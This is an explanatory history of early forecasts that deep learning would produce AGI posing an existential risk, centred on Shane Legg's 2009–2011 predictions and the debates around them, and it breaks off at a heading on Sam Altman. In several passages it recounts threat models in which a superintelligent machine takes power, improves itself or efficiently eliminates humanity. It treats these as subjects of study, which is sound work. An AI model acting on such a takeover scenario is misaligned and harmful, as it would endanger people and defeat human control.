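# Early predictions that deep learning would lead to artificial general intelligence and existential risk

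## What were deep learning, AGI and existential risk taken to mean around 2010?

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Between about 2006 and 2017, it grew from a minority interest into the main method of artificial intelligence. During those years, a small number of researchers and writers came to believe that neural networks might lead within decades to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to do practically any cognitive task a human can do, and that such a system might cause human extinction or permanently end human control of the future. Other people held one view or the other, but few held both, partly because neural networks had such low standing in the field when the period began, and partly because most people who worried about superhuman machines did not expect neural networks to produce them.

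### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a very large formula full of adjustable numbers, its weights. The formula consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A common choice for f is max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Without the kink at zero, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, so the extra layers would add nothing.

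LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the method's main developers, explained the training in a review for *Nature*, with the example of sorting pictures into houses, cars, people and pets. The network turns each picture into one score per category, and at first the scores are useless. A formula measures the error E, the distance between those scores and the right answer. The training program then works out, for each weight w, how much E would rise if w went up slightly, and moves w a small step the other way:

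w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. Backpropagation finds all these slopes efficiently. It starts at the output, where the error can be measured directly, and works back layer by layer using the chain rule of calculus. If x affects y and y affects z, the effect of x on z is the product of the two effects. Each round changes the network very little, so it becomes accurate only after repeating the process over thousands or even trillions of examples, according to Understanding AI's lay explainer *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

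In a deep network trained on images, the first layer typically responds to edges, the second to small arrangements of edges, and later layers to parts of objects and then whole objects. Training produces these features without anyone designing them. Engineers previously chose by hand which properties of an image or sound a program should measure, which took years of specialist work for each new kind of data. A few people took deep learning so seriously because a procedure that finds its own features might work as a general method.

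### Why most of the field had given up

Several groups discovered backpropagation independently in the 1970s and 1980s, and Yann LeCun used it at Bell Labs to read handwriting. Yet by the late 1990s, as LeCun and his co-authors recalled, machine-learning researchers had largely abandoned neural networks, and specialists in vision and speech ignored them. Researchers commonly believed, mostly wrongly, that training would get stuck in a poor local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change can improve even though a much better one exists. Large networks nearly always reach solutions of similar quality, wherever they start.

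In *Learning multiple layers of representation*, Hinton also conceded that backpropagation needed labelled data and did not work well in deep networks. Edge's *The Neural Net Reloaded* attributes the decline of neural networks partly to the cognitive scientists Steven Pinker and Alan Prince, who in 1988 attacked them as an account of how children acquire language, two decades after Marvin Minsky attacked the whole approach.

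### The milestones, 2006 to 2017

In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto found a way around the training problem. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) describes how they trained a network one layer at a time. The first layer learns to model the raw data without labels, its output becomes the data for the next layer, and a final pass adjusts the whole stack. Their deep belief network misread 1.25% of the 10,000 handwritten digits in a standard test, against 1.4% for support vector machines, a leading rival method, and 1.5% for the best ordinary backpropagation networks. The margin was slim, but people were impressed that a deep network had learned anything useful.

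The second obstacle was speed. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng moved training onto graphics cards, chips that run thousands of small calculations at once. Their version ran up to 70 times faster than one on an ordinary dual-core processor, and it cut training time for a network with 100 million adjustable numbers from several weeks to about a day. The deep belief networks they found in earlier papers had 1.6 to 3.8 million. In the same year, the layer-by-layer approach broke a record on a small-vocabulary speech benchmark.

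*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a journal reprint of a 2012 conference paper, described AlexNet, a network with 60 million weights trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. On test images, its five best guesses missed the right label 17.0% of the time, well below the previous best error rate. Popular histories tend to start the story with AlexNet, but not everyone accepts that. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* objected to the claim by LeCun and colleagues that the mainstream had neglected convolutional networks, the kind used to read images, until 2012. Such networks, running on graphics cards, had already won a traffic-sign contest in 2011 with results he described as twice as good as human ones. Schmidhuber had a stake in the dispute because the winning entry came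 from his own laboratory, but the 2011 result does show that the revival was under way before AlexNet.

In 2013 researchers at DeepMind, a London company, combined a deep network with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a score instead of labelled answers. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the program the raw screen pixels of seven video games, the changes in score, a signal for the end of the game and the list of legal moves. With the same design and settings for every game, the program did better than all earlier methods on six of the games and better than an expert human player on three. Some other Atari games took years longer. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, dates success across 57 Atari games to 2020.

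DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, June 2017) introduced the transformer, a network for translating text. Earlier translation networks mostly worked through a sentence one word at a time, and each step needed the result of the one before. For each word, a transformer computes a weighted average over the other words, and during training it can do this for all positions at once. It set a record for English-to-French translation by a single model after training for 3.5 days on eight graphics processors, a small fraction of the computation used to train its best competitors.

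Anyone who made a forecast in 2010 had seen only the first two of these. The evidence at the time was a slightly better system for reading digits, a record speech recognition result on a small vocabulary, and much faster training.

### The words for what might come

The fullest plain-language glossary of the subject from around 2010 was the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which dates from about 2011. It came from the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. The FAQ contrasted machines that surpass people at one task, such as chess or detecting underwater mines, with the general intelligence that lets humans handle problems neither evolution nor training prepared them for. AGI meant a machine with this general intelligence.

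The institute borrowed its definition of intelligence from the AI researcher Shane Legg, under which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition does not mention consciousness or resemblance to the brain, and it makes general intelligence something that can be scored. The Atari experiment at DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded, reads like a small test of general intelligence in this sense, since it used one design for seven different games.

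Most surveys used the phrase "human-level machine intelligence" for roughly the same thing as AGI, but each worded it differently, and a machine that can hold most jobs is not quite a machine that can do anything a person can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence, a stronger notion, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skill. In 2002 he had also given existential risk its usual meaning, a threat either to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to reduce its prospects drastically and permanently. This definition excludes a disaster that kills millions and leaves the rest to recover, though it may include a world in which people survive but machines have permanently taken every important decision away from them. Yudkowsky called the remedy "Friendly AI", meaning an advanced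 AI that reliably acts for humanity's benefit.

Deep learning hardly appears in this vocabulary. When the institute listed routes to AGI, neural networks shared the first entry with evolutionary algorithms, as ways to build "dozens of separate components" that someone would then have to piece together. The other routes were to approximate a mathematical ideal of intelligence, or to write a "seed" program that could rewrite itself. Brain emulation had its own entry elsewhere. The list did not include the idea that one network and one training procedure might be enough. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) describes the same split in retrospect. In its account, the safety thinking of the 2000s used tools from decision theory to model AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value, and the deep learning revolution appears only as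 an interlude in 2012.

### Two inherited ideas

The oldest argument in this literature comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, written in 1965, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The first step follows from the definition, but the explosion also depends on a premise Good did not establish, that each improvement makes the next one no harder to find.

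Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention humans need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The institute's FAQ oddly leaves out that condition, although control was the institute's main concern. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge included it in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* and explicitly raised the possibility of human extinction. Good was not a pessimist, however, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

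I. J. Good also leaned towards neural networks. In 1962 he suggested that programming alone might not be enough, and that a machine might need partly random networks with something of the brain's biological structure. By 1965 he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain artificial neural circuitry on a vast scale. The founding text of the intelligence explosion therefore already contained rough versions of both later views. In it, Good also thought it more probable than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

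Earlier writers had also left a method for estimating when such things might happen. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, plotted how much computing power a fixed sum of money had bought over the decades. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he extended the curve until it passed his estimate of the human brain's computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made similar estimates. Bostrom reasoned similarly in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, but acknowledged the argument's weak points. He noted that more money would not speed up progress much, since a machine performing three trillion operations a second had cost the US government $94 million. The forecast therefore depended on Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, which physical limits will eventually end.

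A curve like Kurzweil's gives a date for the hardware but not the program to run on it. People who thought that simple networks would become intelligent once they were large enough could take the date of AGI almost directly from the chart, while those who thought the right program was still missing could accept the whole chart and conclude nothing about AGI. Such forecasting had little standing outside these circles. The astronomer Martin Rees, who took other threats to humanity very seriously, placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe".

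### The joint claim and its neighbours

The joint claim is that deep learning may reach AGI within decades and that AGI may be an existential risk. Its two parts are independent, so a person could accept both, either one alone, or neither.

| | Thought neural networks or sheer computing power might bring AGI within decades | Doubted it |
|---|---|---|
| Thought AGI might be an existential risk | Shane Legg | The Singularity Institute |
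| Did not stress the risk | Ray Kurzweil | Rodney Brooks |

Legg put human-level machine intelligence at around 2028 and thought it might be fatal to humanity.

The Singularity Institute warned of existential risk from AI without tying it to deep learning. In a statement of its position, it argued that the threat came from indifference, since human survival takes scarce resources and an AI might have other uses for them. It also suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight", which faster chips would not solve. This did not rule out AGI coming soon, and Yudkowsky expected the intelligence explosion by 2060.

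Kurzweil is hard to place because his forecast rested on computing power and on copying the brain's methods, and only loosely on the layered networks of 2006. He expected human-level machines by about 2030 and a "singularity", a point of runaway change, in 2045. Burden and colleagues contrast his confidence that humans could control such machines with Vinge's alarm. Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, accepted that an intelligence explosion might happen one day, but probably not in the twenty-first century. His view implies that nobody alive at the time needed to plan for a superintelligence, but not that one would be safe.

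### Who counts as an early predictor

A person counts only if they stated both halves of the joint claim in texts, talks or recorded interviews dated 2017 or earlier. The halves may come from different documents, and neither has to be stated confidently, since both are worded with "may". A forecast of AGI in which neural networks play no important part does not satisfy the first half, however early it was made.

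Later recollections are weaker evidence and need a label wherever they appear, because people who turned out to be right can easily remember having been surer than they were. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, credits "a few pioneers in connectionism", the early neural-network school, with the belief that simple networks become generally intelligent given enough computing power and data. He may well be right, but he wrote after GPT-3, a language model whose abilities he admits surprised him too, and an essay from 2020 cannot establish what anyone believed in 2010.

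## How did Shane Legg arrive at 2028, and what danger did he see?

Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, left the fullest record of anyone who predicted early that deep learning would lead to both AGI and existential risk. In 2009, when deep learning had produced few results, he named 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AGI. His probability distribution extended further after 2025 than before it, so its mean was 2028. He published his reasons, debated them with a critic, and in 2011 gave a rough estimate of the chance of human extinction.

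Legg had his date, however, before he found the new grounds for it between 2008 and 2011. He wrote in December 2009 that he had been predicting 2025 for ten years, and a year later he traced the forecast to 1999. Hinton's group published its deep belief network in 2006, so the date cannot have come from that work. In a 2023 profile in TIME, Legg recalled making the prediction as a software engineer, after he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He was looking back more than twenty years, but his account agrees with the older posts, and the book came out in 1999. The profile gives the predicted date as 2028, but in Legg's own posts the old figure is 2025, and 2028 appears only after he had worked out an average.

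### The thesis of 2008

Legg took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he began a PhD in Lugano, Switzerland, under the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. His thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), is mostly about AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, favours the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It is a tool for proving theorems, since running it would take infinite computing power.

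Legg proved that a program able to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must itself be complex. The university's notice of his thesis defence, USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), states that, as a consequence, simple but extremely powerful AI algorithms are impossible. But the theorem covers sequences that might take any amount of time to compute. Legg noted that many of the difficulties disappear with even a weak limit on that time, and he thought practical work should aim at these easier sequences.

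In the closing chapter, Legg tried to show only that nobody could rule out intelligent machines, not that they would arrive or when. He argued that the brain is a physical machine and that better ones are possible. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time could use 10 megawatts. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres a second, and he put the speed in a chip's wires at 300 million metres a second.

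Legg then considered three routes: scaling AIXI down, copying the brain, and evolving an intelligence inside a computer. He did not single out neural networks, mentioning them only once, alongside Bayesian networks and reasoning engines, as a possible source of a theoretical breakthrough. He said breakthroughs are too unpredictable for anyone to estimate their chances.

The passage most important to his later forecast describes the neocortex, the part of the brain mainly responsible for vision, language, planning and logical thought. It has nearly the same six-layered structure everywhere, although its regions do very different jobs. In one experiment, researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that the visual region received signals from the ears and the auditory region from the eyes, and each region learned to process its new input. This suggests that the whole neocortex runs one learning process,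 and that its regions differ because they receive different signals. If so, an engineer would have to understand one mechanism instead of hundreds.

For hardware, Legg used a crude estimate from Moravec and Kurzweil that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 performed 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). Legg reckoned that if the estimate was a hundred times too low, people would have to wait ten years for a powerful enough computer.

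Legg discusses the danger in the last few pages. He expected that soon after the first convincing demonstration of general intelligence in a machine, people would build a much larger one, and he quoted I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion that would follow. Like the Singularity Institute in its FAQ, he left out Good's condition that the machine be docile. He argued that humans dominate the Earth through intelligence, not size, strength or speed, so a machine far more intelligent than humans would hold enormous power. By his definition of intelligence, it could achieve a vast range of goals, which he thought would come close to "absolute power". The outcome might be a "nightmare scenario" or an age of unprecedented prosperity.

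He concluded that people should prepare early, even if the probability was small. Ethical thinking has historically lagged behind technology, and he pointed out that societies debated racial and gender equality for centuries. If people waited until intelligent machines seemed likely, they would have no time to think the problem through.

Legg argued carefully in his thesis for taking the subject seriously, but he said little about the danger itself. He did not explain why a superintelligent machine would turn its power against people, or mention extinction by name. He also gave no date for AGI. The thesis alone therefore does not make him an early predictor, although people sometimes treat it as the origin of his forecast.

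He was less guarded in *Interview with Shane Legg*, where he told Jonathan Despres that he expected a boom in AI around 2020, then a decade of rapid progress, and human-level AI in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened". He thought the risks would become practically important only after that. The interview is undated but probably from 2008 or 2009, since Legg referred to his thesis and seems to have meant the 2010s by "the next decade". By then he was interested in recurrent neural networks, which feed their own output back in as input and so can handle sequences. He thought they were ripe for a revolution and hoped to take part. He also wanted to contribute to AI safety, but found the problem so tricky that he was "not expecting much".

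### The Halloween Scenario

By October 2009 Legg had moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London. On the afternoon of 31 October he gave a public talk at nearby Birkbeck College. The Lecture List's entry, *Machine super intelligence*, lists the UK Transhumanist Association as the organiser and includes seven topics, the last of which was whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea.

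Two days later David Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reported that about 50 people had come, and described the last of Legg's 43 slides. It was a picture of the early 2020s with three assumptions:

1. Desktop computers that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second are widely available.
2. AI researchers have powerful algorithms that "explain and replicate deep belief networks".
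3. Scientists understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

Legg concluded that many research groups would be working on AGI designs modelled on the brain, and that some would get promising results and gain access to the supercomputers of the day, which would perform 10¹⁸ operations a second. The problem, he thought, was that there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

A group could develop a program on desktop machines, where it was not quite at human level and seemed manageable, and then move it to hardware a thousand times faster. Wood feared that superintelligence might then appear suddenly, with unpredictable results. This could happen without recklessness or malice if researchers followed up a promising result in the normal way before the theory needed to make it safe existed.

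The second assumption is oddly worded, since researchers could already build deep belief networks in 2009. Wood may have garbled the slide. He also linked restricted Boltzmann machines, the layers from which Hinton's group had built its network, to the assumption about reward in the brain, though they have no obvious connection to it. Legg spent much of the talk on MC-AIXI, which had little to do with deep learning. It was a cut-down version of AIXI that could run on a real computer. It had learned noughts and crosses, simple mazes and a form of Pac-Man without any built-in strategy, and was starting to learn draughts.

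Wood saw two possible responses and liked neither. One was to shift effort from AGI to Friendly AI, which would be very hard because independent groups in many countries do the research. The other was to find reasons to think AGI would take longer, which he considered reckless. A reader of his post argued that people could probably make AGI friendly only after they understood how it worked, which might be too late. Legg came to a similar view within two years.

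### The argument of December 2009

Legg set out his full reasoning that December in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, the latest of his yearly reviews of his predictions. He began with hardware. He had plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years and extended the line, first to two machines already under construction and then, more speculatively, to one that IBM was discussing for 2019. He projected about 10¹⁸ FLOPS by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030, "even if things slow down a bit". His projection does allow for a slowdown, since growth from 10¹⁵ in 2008 to 10¹⁸ in 2020 means doubling roughly every 14 months, while the further hundredfold increase by 2030 needs doubling only every 18 months.

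The figure for 2020 is a hundred times what the brain needs, according to the estimate in Legg's thesis, and the figure for 2030 is ten thousand times. Legg inferred that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back any more, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. This conclusion would change little even if the brain estimate were badly wrong.

Small machines were catching up as well. A PC with two high-end graphics cards could perform about 10¹³ operations a second on matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in training a neural network. Legg had read a paper in which weaker cards trained large deep belief networks around 100 times faster than an ordinary processor. He did not name the paper, but it may have been one by Raina, Madhavan and Ng, who reported speedups of up to 70 times.

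A reader objected that the brain runs on only 30 watts, so something must be wrong with the whole direction of computer hardware. Legg replied that the energy a processor uses rises with the square of its clock speed. At a tenth of the speed, a processor needs a hundredth of the energy, so a hundred slow processors use no more energy than one fast one. Together they do ten times as much work, provided the task splits into many small parts. Graphics cards were moving in this direction, and the brain is an extreme case, with billions of neurons that fire a few hundred times a second.

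Then came the algorithms. Legg thought the brain looked like "a fairly sensible" AGI design, and the part that scientists understood best was the system that learns from reward. It appeared to use temporal difference learning, a method that computer scientists had developed for machines. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward it can expect in future from situation s. When it moves to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it corrects the old estimate:

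V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets measures surprise, meaning how much better or worse things look now than a moment ago. The number γ, a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. Legg knew the method well. In his thesis he had tested a version derived by Hutter that replaces α with a formula, so nobody has to tune it by hand.

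The brain is a working general intelligence, so if reinforcement learning plays an important part in it, then reinforcement learning can be part of a workable AGI design. People had often told Legg that the method had nothing to do with AGI. Each such hint from neuroscience narrows the range of designs a researcher has to search. Leading experts assured Legg that they already had a pretty good idea of how the brain's reward learning works and would understand it within ten years. One reader of the post, however, had read a fair number of neuroscience papers that year and had seen nothing distinctly relevant to AGI.

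Legg called the cortex the "really tough nut" and doubted that neuroscientists would understand it well enough within five years to help AGI researchers, so he expected machine learning to get around the problem. He guessed that within ten years, work on deep belief networks and a few related methods would produce something powerful enough to do the cortex's job inside an AGI. The related methods included slow feature analysis, which looks for the features of a signal that change slowly, and "liquid computation", which uses a fixed, tangled network as a kind of memory.

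This guess was the first time in these documents that Legg tied his forecast to deep learning. A deep network would supply perception and a layered model of the world, and a reinforcement learning system would use that model to choose actions. He did not claim that a large enough network would be intelligent by itself. DeepMind's 2013 Atari program combined a network with reinforcement learning in roughly this way, on a small scale.

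Some steps in Legg's argument are stronger than others. The hardware trend was decades old, and specialists supported the claim about reward learning. The claim about the cortex was a guess, as Legg said, and he planned to spend most of the following year looking into it. He expected all the parts to be ready by about 2020, but his argument doesn't include an estimate of how long it would take to put them together. There is therefore little support for choosing 2025 over, say, 2040, except that he had been saying 2025 since 1999. In the comments he admitted that some "serious mountains" remained in the technical details.

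### Carl Shulman's objection

Legg ended the post by giving a 90% probability to the years 2018 to 2036. In the first comment, Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, objected more to how narrow the range was than to the date. He asked whether most people as clever as Legg, and as knowledgeable about AI and neuroscience, would make similar predictions. It seemed to him that they would not, and if so, Legg needed a good explanation for their different conclusions before he could be 90% sure.

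Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use for AGI and thought about the growth of computing power. Those he had asked gave estimates roughly the same as his. He conceded that this was "quite likely a selection bias", both in whom he asked and in who bothers to study all three subjects.

Shulman then cited a counterexample, Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, who was an expert in both AI and neuroscience and disagreed very strongly, especially with the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. He said Tenenbaum approached the question from cognitive science, which Legg found shaky and speculative, "almost like philosophy rather than science". When Shulman asked how much cognitive science he had read, Legg said he had not read a lot.

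Shulman had the stronger argument. Legg's defence works only if the few people who combine his interests are better judges than everyone else, and someone who already expects AGI soon is more likely to combine those interests. This suggests that Legg should have spread his probability more widely, though it does not show that 2025 was a bad central estimate. Legg also said he hoped Tenenbaum was right, so he evidently did not want AGI to arrive as soon as he forecast.

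### DeepMind

Legg expected AGI to be dangerous but went on to found a company to build it. He had in effect already explained why in another 2009 blog post, about how to fund safe AGI. In it he criticised the Singularity Institute, which, as he understood it, thought AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could produce anything safe. Legg thought that betting everything on one such project meant "almost certain failure". He preferred a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. General ideas about safety would develop in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

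Legg met Demis Hassabis, another researcher at University College London, in 2009. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis, to develop AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems. The plan fits Legg's belief that safety researchers need a real design to work on, although it relies on one company with one research programme instead of the portfolio of competing teams he had described. It also carries the risk he had warned of in his thesis, that people leave the hard thinking until AGI is close and then run out of time.

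Legg had published the mode, mean and 90% region of his forecast before DeepMind existed, and he did not bring the date forward afterwards, so the financial interest the company gave him in the idea that AGI was near cannot explain the forecast. TIME reports that he used to raise the timing and risks of AGI with job applicants to see how they reacted, and that he later said many found such talk "completely bonkers".

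### The risk answers of June 2011

In June 2011 Legg answered written questions for LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worried about AI. His answers are the clearest early statement of how dangerous he thought AGI was, though he hedged nearly all of them.

The interviewer asked Legg for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI". Legg thought humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play some part, but he distinguished extinction within a million years from extinction within about a year of human-level AI. For the latter, he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He doubted that anyone had a good estimate.

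People who quote this answer easily overlook that the question assumed someone had built the AI badly. Legg's figures are therefore not his overall probability of extinction, which would also depend on how likely he thought a badly built AI was. It is also easy to overlook that he offered the two numbers, which differ by a factor of ten, to show how little he knew, not as the ends of a calculated range.

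Legg ranked the risks more firmly. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and put an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. He thought prolonged human suffering quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it "pretty efficiently". One reader objected that such a machine would probably keep some humans because their history would be useful to it, but he expected humans to dwindle to a tiny fraction of one percent of what he called the ecosystem. That could still count as an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

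Legg was also unsure how fast AI would progress after human-level AGI. He expected the human team behind the first system to scale it up well past human level, and the machine to begin improving itself only then. This is close to the Halloween Scenario, in which researchers move their program to a supercomputer. But he now thought self-improvement "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from each addition of computing power. If so, a machine a thousand times faster might be only a little cleverer, and the scenario's most frightening step would not happen.

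Asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI, Legg called it a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, and he did not see how they could make something safe without knowing what it was. He thought they could usefully settle some theoretical questions, but that abstract analysis without a concrete understanding of AGI would be "very shaky". He had become less confident in pure theory since 2008, when he hoped that AIXI theory might help people study the safety of intelligent machines.

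A reader replied that understanding AGI is not the same as trying to build one. Researchers could study a class of designs on paper, verify that the class is safe, and only then explore designs within it. This would work if someone could describe a class broad enough to contain a working AGI and narrow enough to prove things about. In 2011 nobody had done so, which supports Legg's practical point, but it does not follow that building AGI was the safest course.

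Legg thought the problem deserved much more money, but that money alone would help little and could do harm, because the real obstacle was cultural. He expected serious study of the risk to stay on the fringe until people believed that AGI might arrive in their lifetimes. He thought awareness was too low, but feared that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

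### How wide was the forecast?

In the same interview, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050, assuming no war or disaster interfered. On 31 December 2011, he wrote that his forecast was still a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, provided that "nothing crazy" happened, such as a nuclear war. This differs slightly from the forecast he gave in the interview six months earlier.

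A log-normal distribution suits waiting times. It starts at zero, rises to a peak and falls away slowly, with a long tail of late dates. Two numbers fix its whole shape, μ for the position and σ for the spread, and three simple formulas follow from them:

mode = exp(μ − σ²), median = exp(μ), mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

Legg's mode was 13 years after the start of 2012, and his mean was 16 years after. The mean of a log-normal distribution divided by its mode is exp(3σ²/2). Setting this equal to 16/13 gives σ² of about 0.138, so μ is ln 13 + 0.138, or about 2.70. The median is therefore exp(2.70), or just under 15 years, which falls around the start of 2027. The 10th and 90th percentiles are exp(μ ± 1.28σ), or about 9 and 24 years.

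| Chance of human-level AI | June 2011, as he answered | December 2011, calculated from the log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by | 2018 | 2021 |
| 50% by | 2028 | 2027 |
| 90% by | 2050 | 2036 |

The tails of the forecast change much more than the middle. The log-normal gives about a 2% chance of AGI by the end of 2018 and less than a 1% chance of it arriving after 2050, whereas Legg had given each 10% in June. The difference in conditions doesn't explain this, because both forecasts assume no major disasters.

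Legg's 90% region of 2009 is a different measure from the 10% and 90% dates. One common way to draw such a region is to cut 5% of the probability from each end. For a log-normal with Legg's mode and mean, counted from the start of 2010, this gives 2019 to 2040. Another is to take the shortest run of years that contains 90% of the probability, which for the same distribution gives 2018 to about 2037. Legg's region, 2018 to 2036, is very close to the second, so he probably used that method. Nearly all the probability outside the region would then fall after it, which means that in 2009 he left roughly a tenth of his probability for the years after 2036. A smooth curve through his three answers of June 2011 leaves about a quarter for those years.

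The width of Legg's forecast probably depended on how he stated it. When someone asked him directly for an early date and a late date, he put them far apart. When he chose a mode and a mean only three years apart, the formula gave him thin tails, and he accepted them. Shulman probably hadn't persuaded him to widen the forecast, since Legg went back to the old distribution in December 2011 and called it unchanged. Legg had settled on a central date of 2027 or 2028 but held the range around it loosely. His own answers of June 2011 support Shulman's complaint that the published range was too narrow.

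Legg also made two predictions that people could check sooner. In June 2011 he said that AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception and carry its understanding from one game to another. In December he forecast an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all learned rather than programmed, and it would solve simple problems, including some new ones.

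## Who else held both views before 2018?

Legg had published both views, with numerical estimates, by 2011. Others who may qualify left less complete records, most of them from after AlexNet's success in 2012, when it took less nerve to make forecasts about neural networks. Some wrote for the public, others wrote private emails that were released years later in a lawsuit, and one has told much of his story from memory.

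| | Deep learning may lead to AGI within decades | AGI may be an existential risk | Both on record by 2017? |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Recalled later, about 2012 | Email to colleagues, about 2015 | Only the risk |
| Demis Hassabis | DeepMind's aim and methods, from 2010 | Press reports on the terms of its sale, 2014 | In part |
| Sam Altman | Public, 2015 | Public, 2015 | Yes |
| Elon Musk | Private email, 2016 | Public, 2014; private email, 2015 | Yes |
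| Ilya Sutskever | Private email, 2017 | Private emails, 2016 and 2017 | Borderline |
| Holden Karnofsky | Public, 2016 | Public, 2016 | Yes, at a low probability |
| Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt | Share in a pooled estimate, 2016 | Joint paper on accidents, 2016 | In part |
| Paul Christiano | Public, 2016 | Public, 2016 | Yes |

### Krueger and the online course

David Krueger became a machine learning researcher largely because he feared human extinction. He knows of only one person who entered the field for that reason before him, Owain Evans, who later supervised him as an intern.

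Krueger first heard about deep learning in the summer of 2009, when he was an undergraduate on a neuroscience research programme in Houston. A professor gave a five-minute talk on it and ended with the standard view that such networks don't work. In late 2012, while deciding what to study next, Krueger took Hinton's free online course. Hinton's group had just won the ImageNet contest, but a smaller demonstration of a network that generated text one character at a time impressed Krueger more. The text rambled, yet it included invented words that looked like real ones.

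Until then he had thought AGI was probably at least a century away. Now it seemed more like a couple of decades, and he decided within an afternoon to join a deep learning group. In 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio was one of his supervisors.

He had started worrying earlier, for his own reasons. He thought that people might, through recklessness or negligence, build a superintelligent machine that wanted to take over the world, though he was never quite convinced that such a machine would necessarily want to. He also thought that competition could drive people to replace themselves with machines bit by bit, much as it kept them working long hours that nobody wanted.

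Krueger wrote this account more than ten years after the events, and he has not produced anything from 2012 that confirms the change in his estimate. His choice of laboratory fits his account, since few people without a strong belief in deep learning would have moved to Montreal for it in 2013.

The evidence for Krueger's view of the risk is better. Around the start of 2015 he told his research group, in an email he has since published, that he agreed more with the alarmists than with their critics, though not entirely. He wanted a radical refocusing of research, but thought political change mattered even more, because many companies and governments would put the immediate rewards of powerful AI ahead of the long-term danger. The email gives no date for AGI, so the evidence for his forecast still depends on his memory.

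### Hassabis and the sale of DeepMind

Deep networks were central to DeepMind's research by 2013, so it is reasonable to think its co-founder, Demis Hassabis, believed they might lead to AGI.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for $500 million according to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016). Press reports at the time said that Google agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal, and this is the usual evidence that Hassabis also saw a danger. If the founders used bargaining power to get the board, they probably cared about how Google would use the technology. But they could have wanted a board without thinking that AI might end humanity, for example to keep the technology out of weapons. A reported contract term is also weaker evidence than a statement by Hassabis himself, so he meets the test only in part.

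### Altman's two posts

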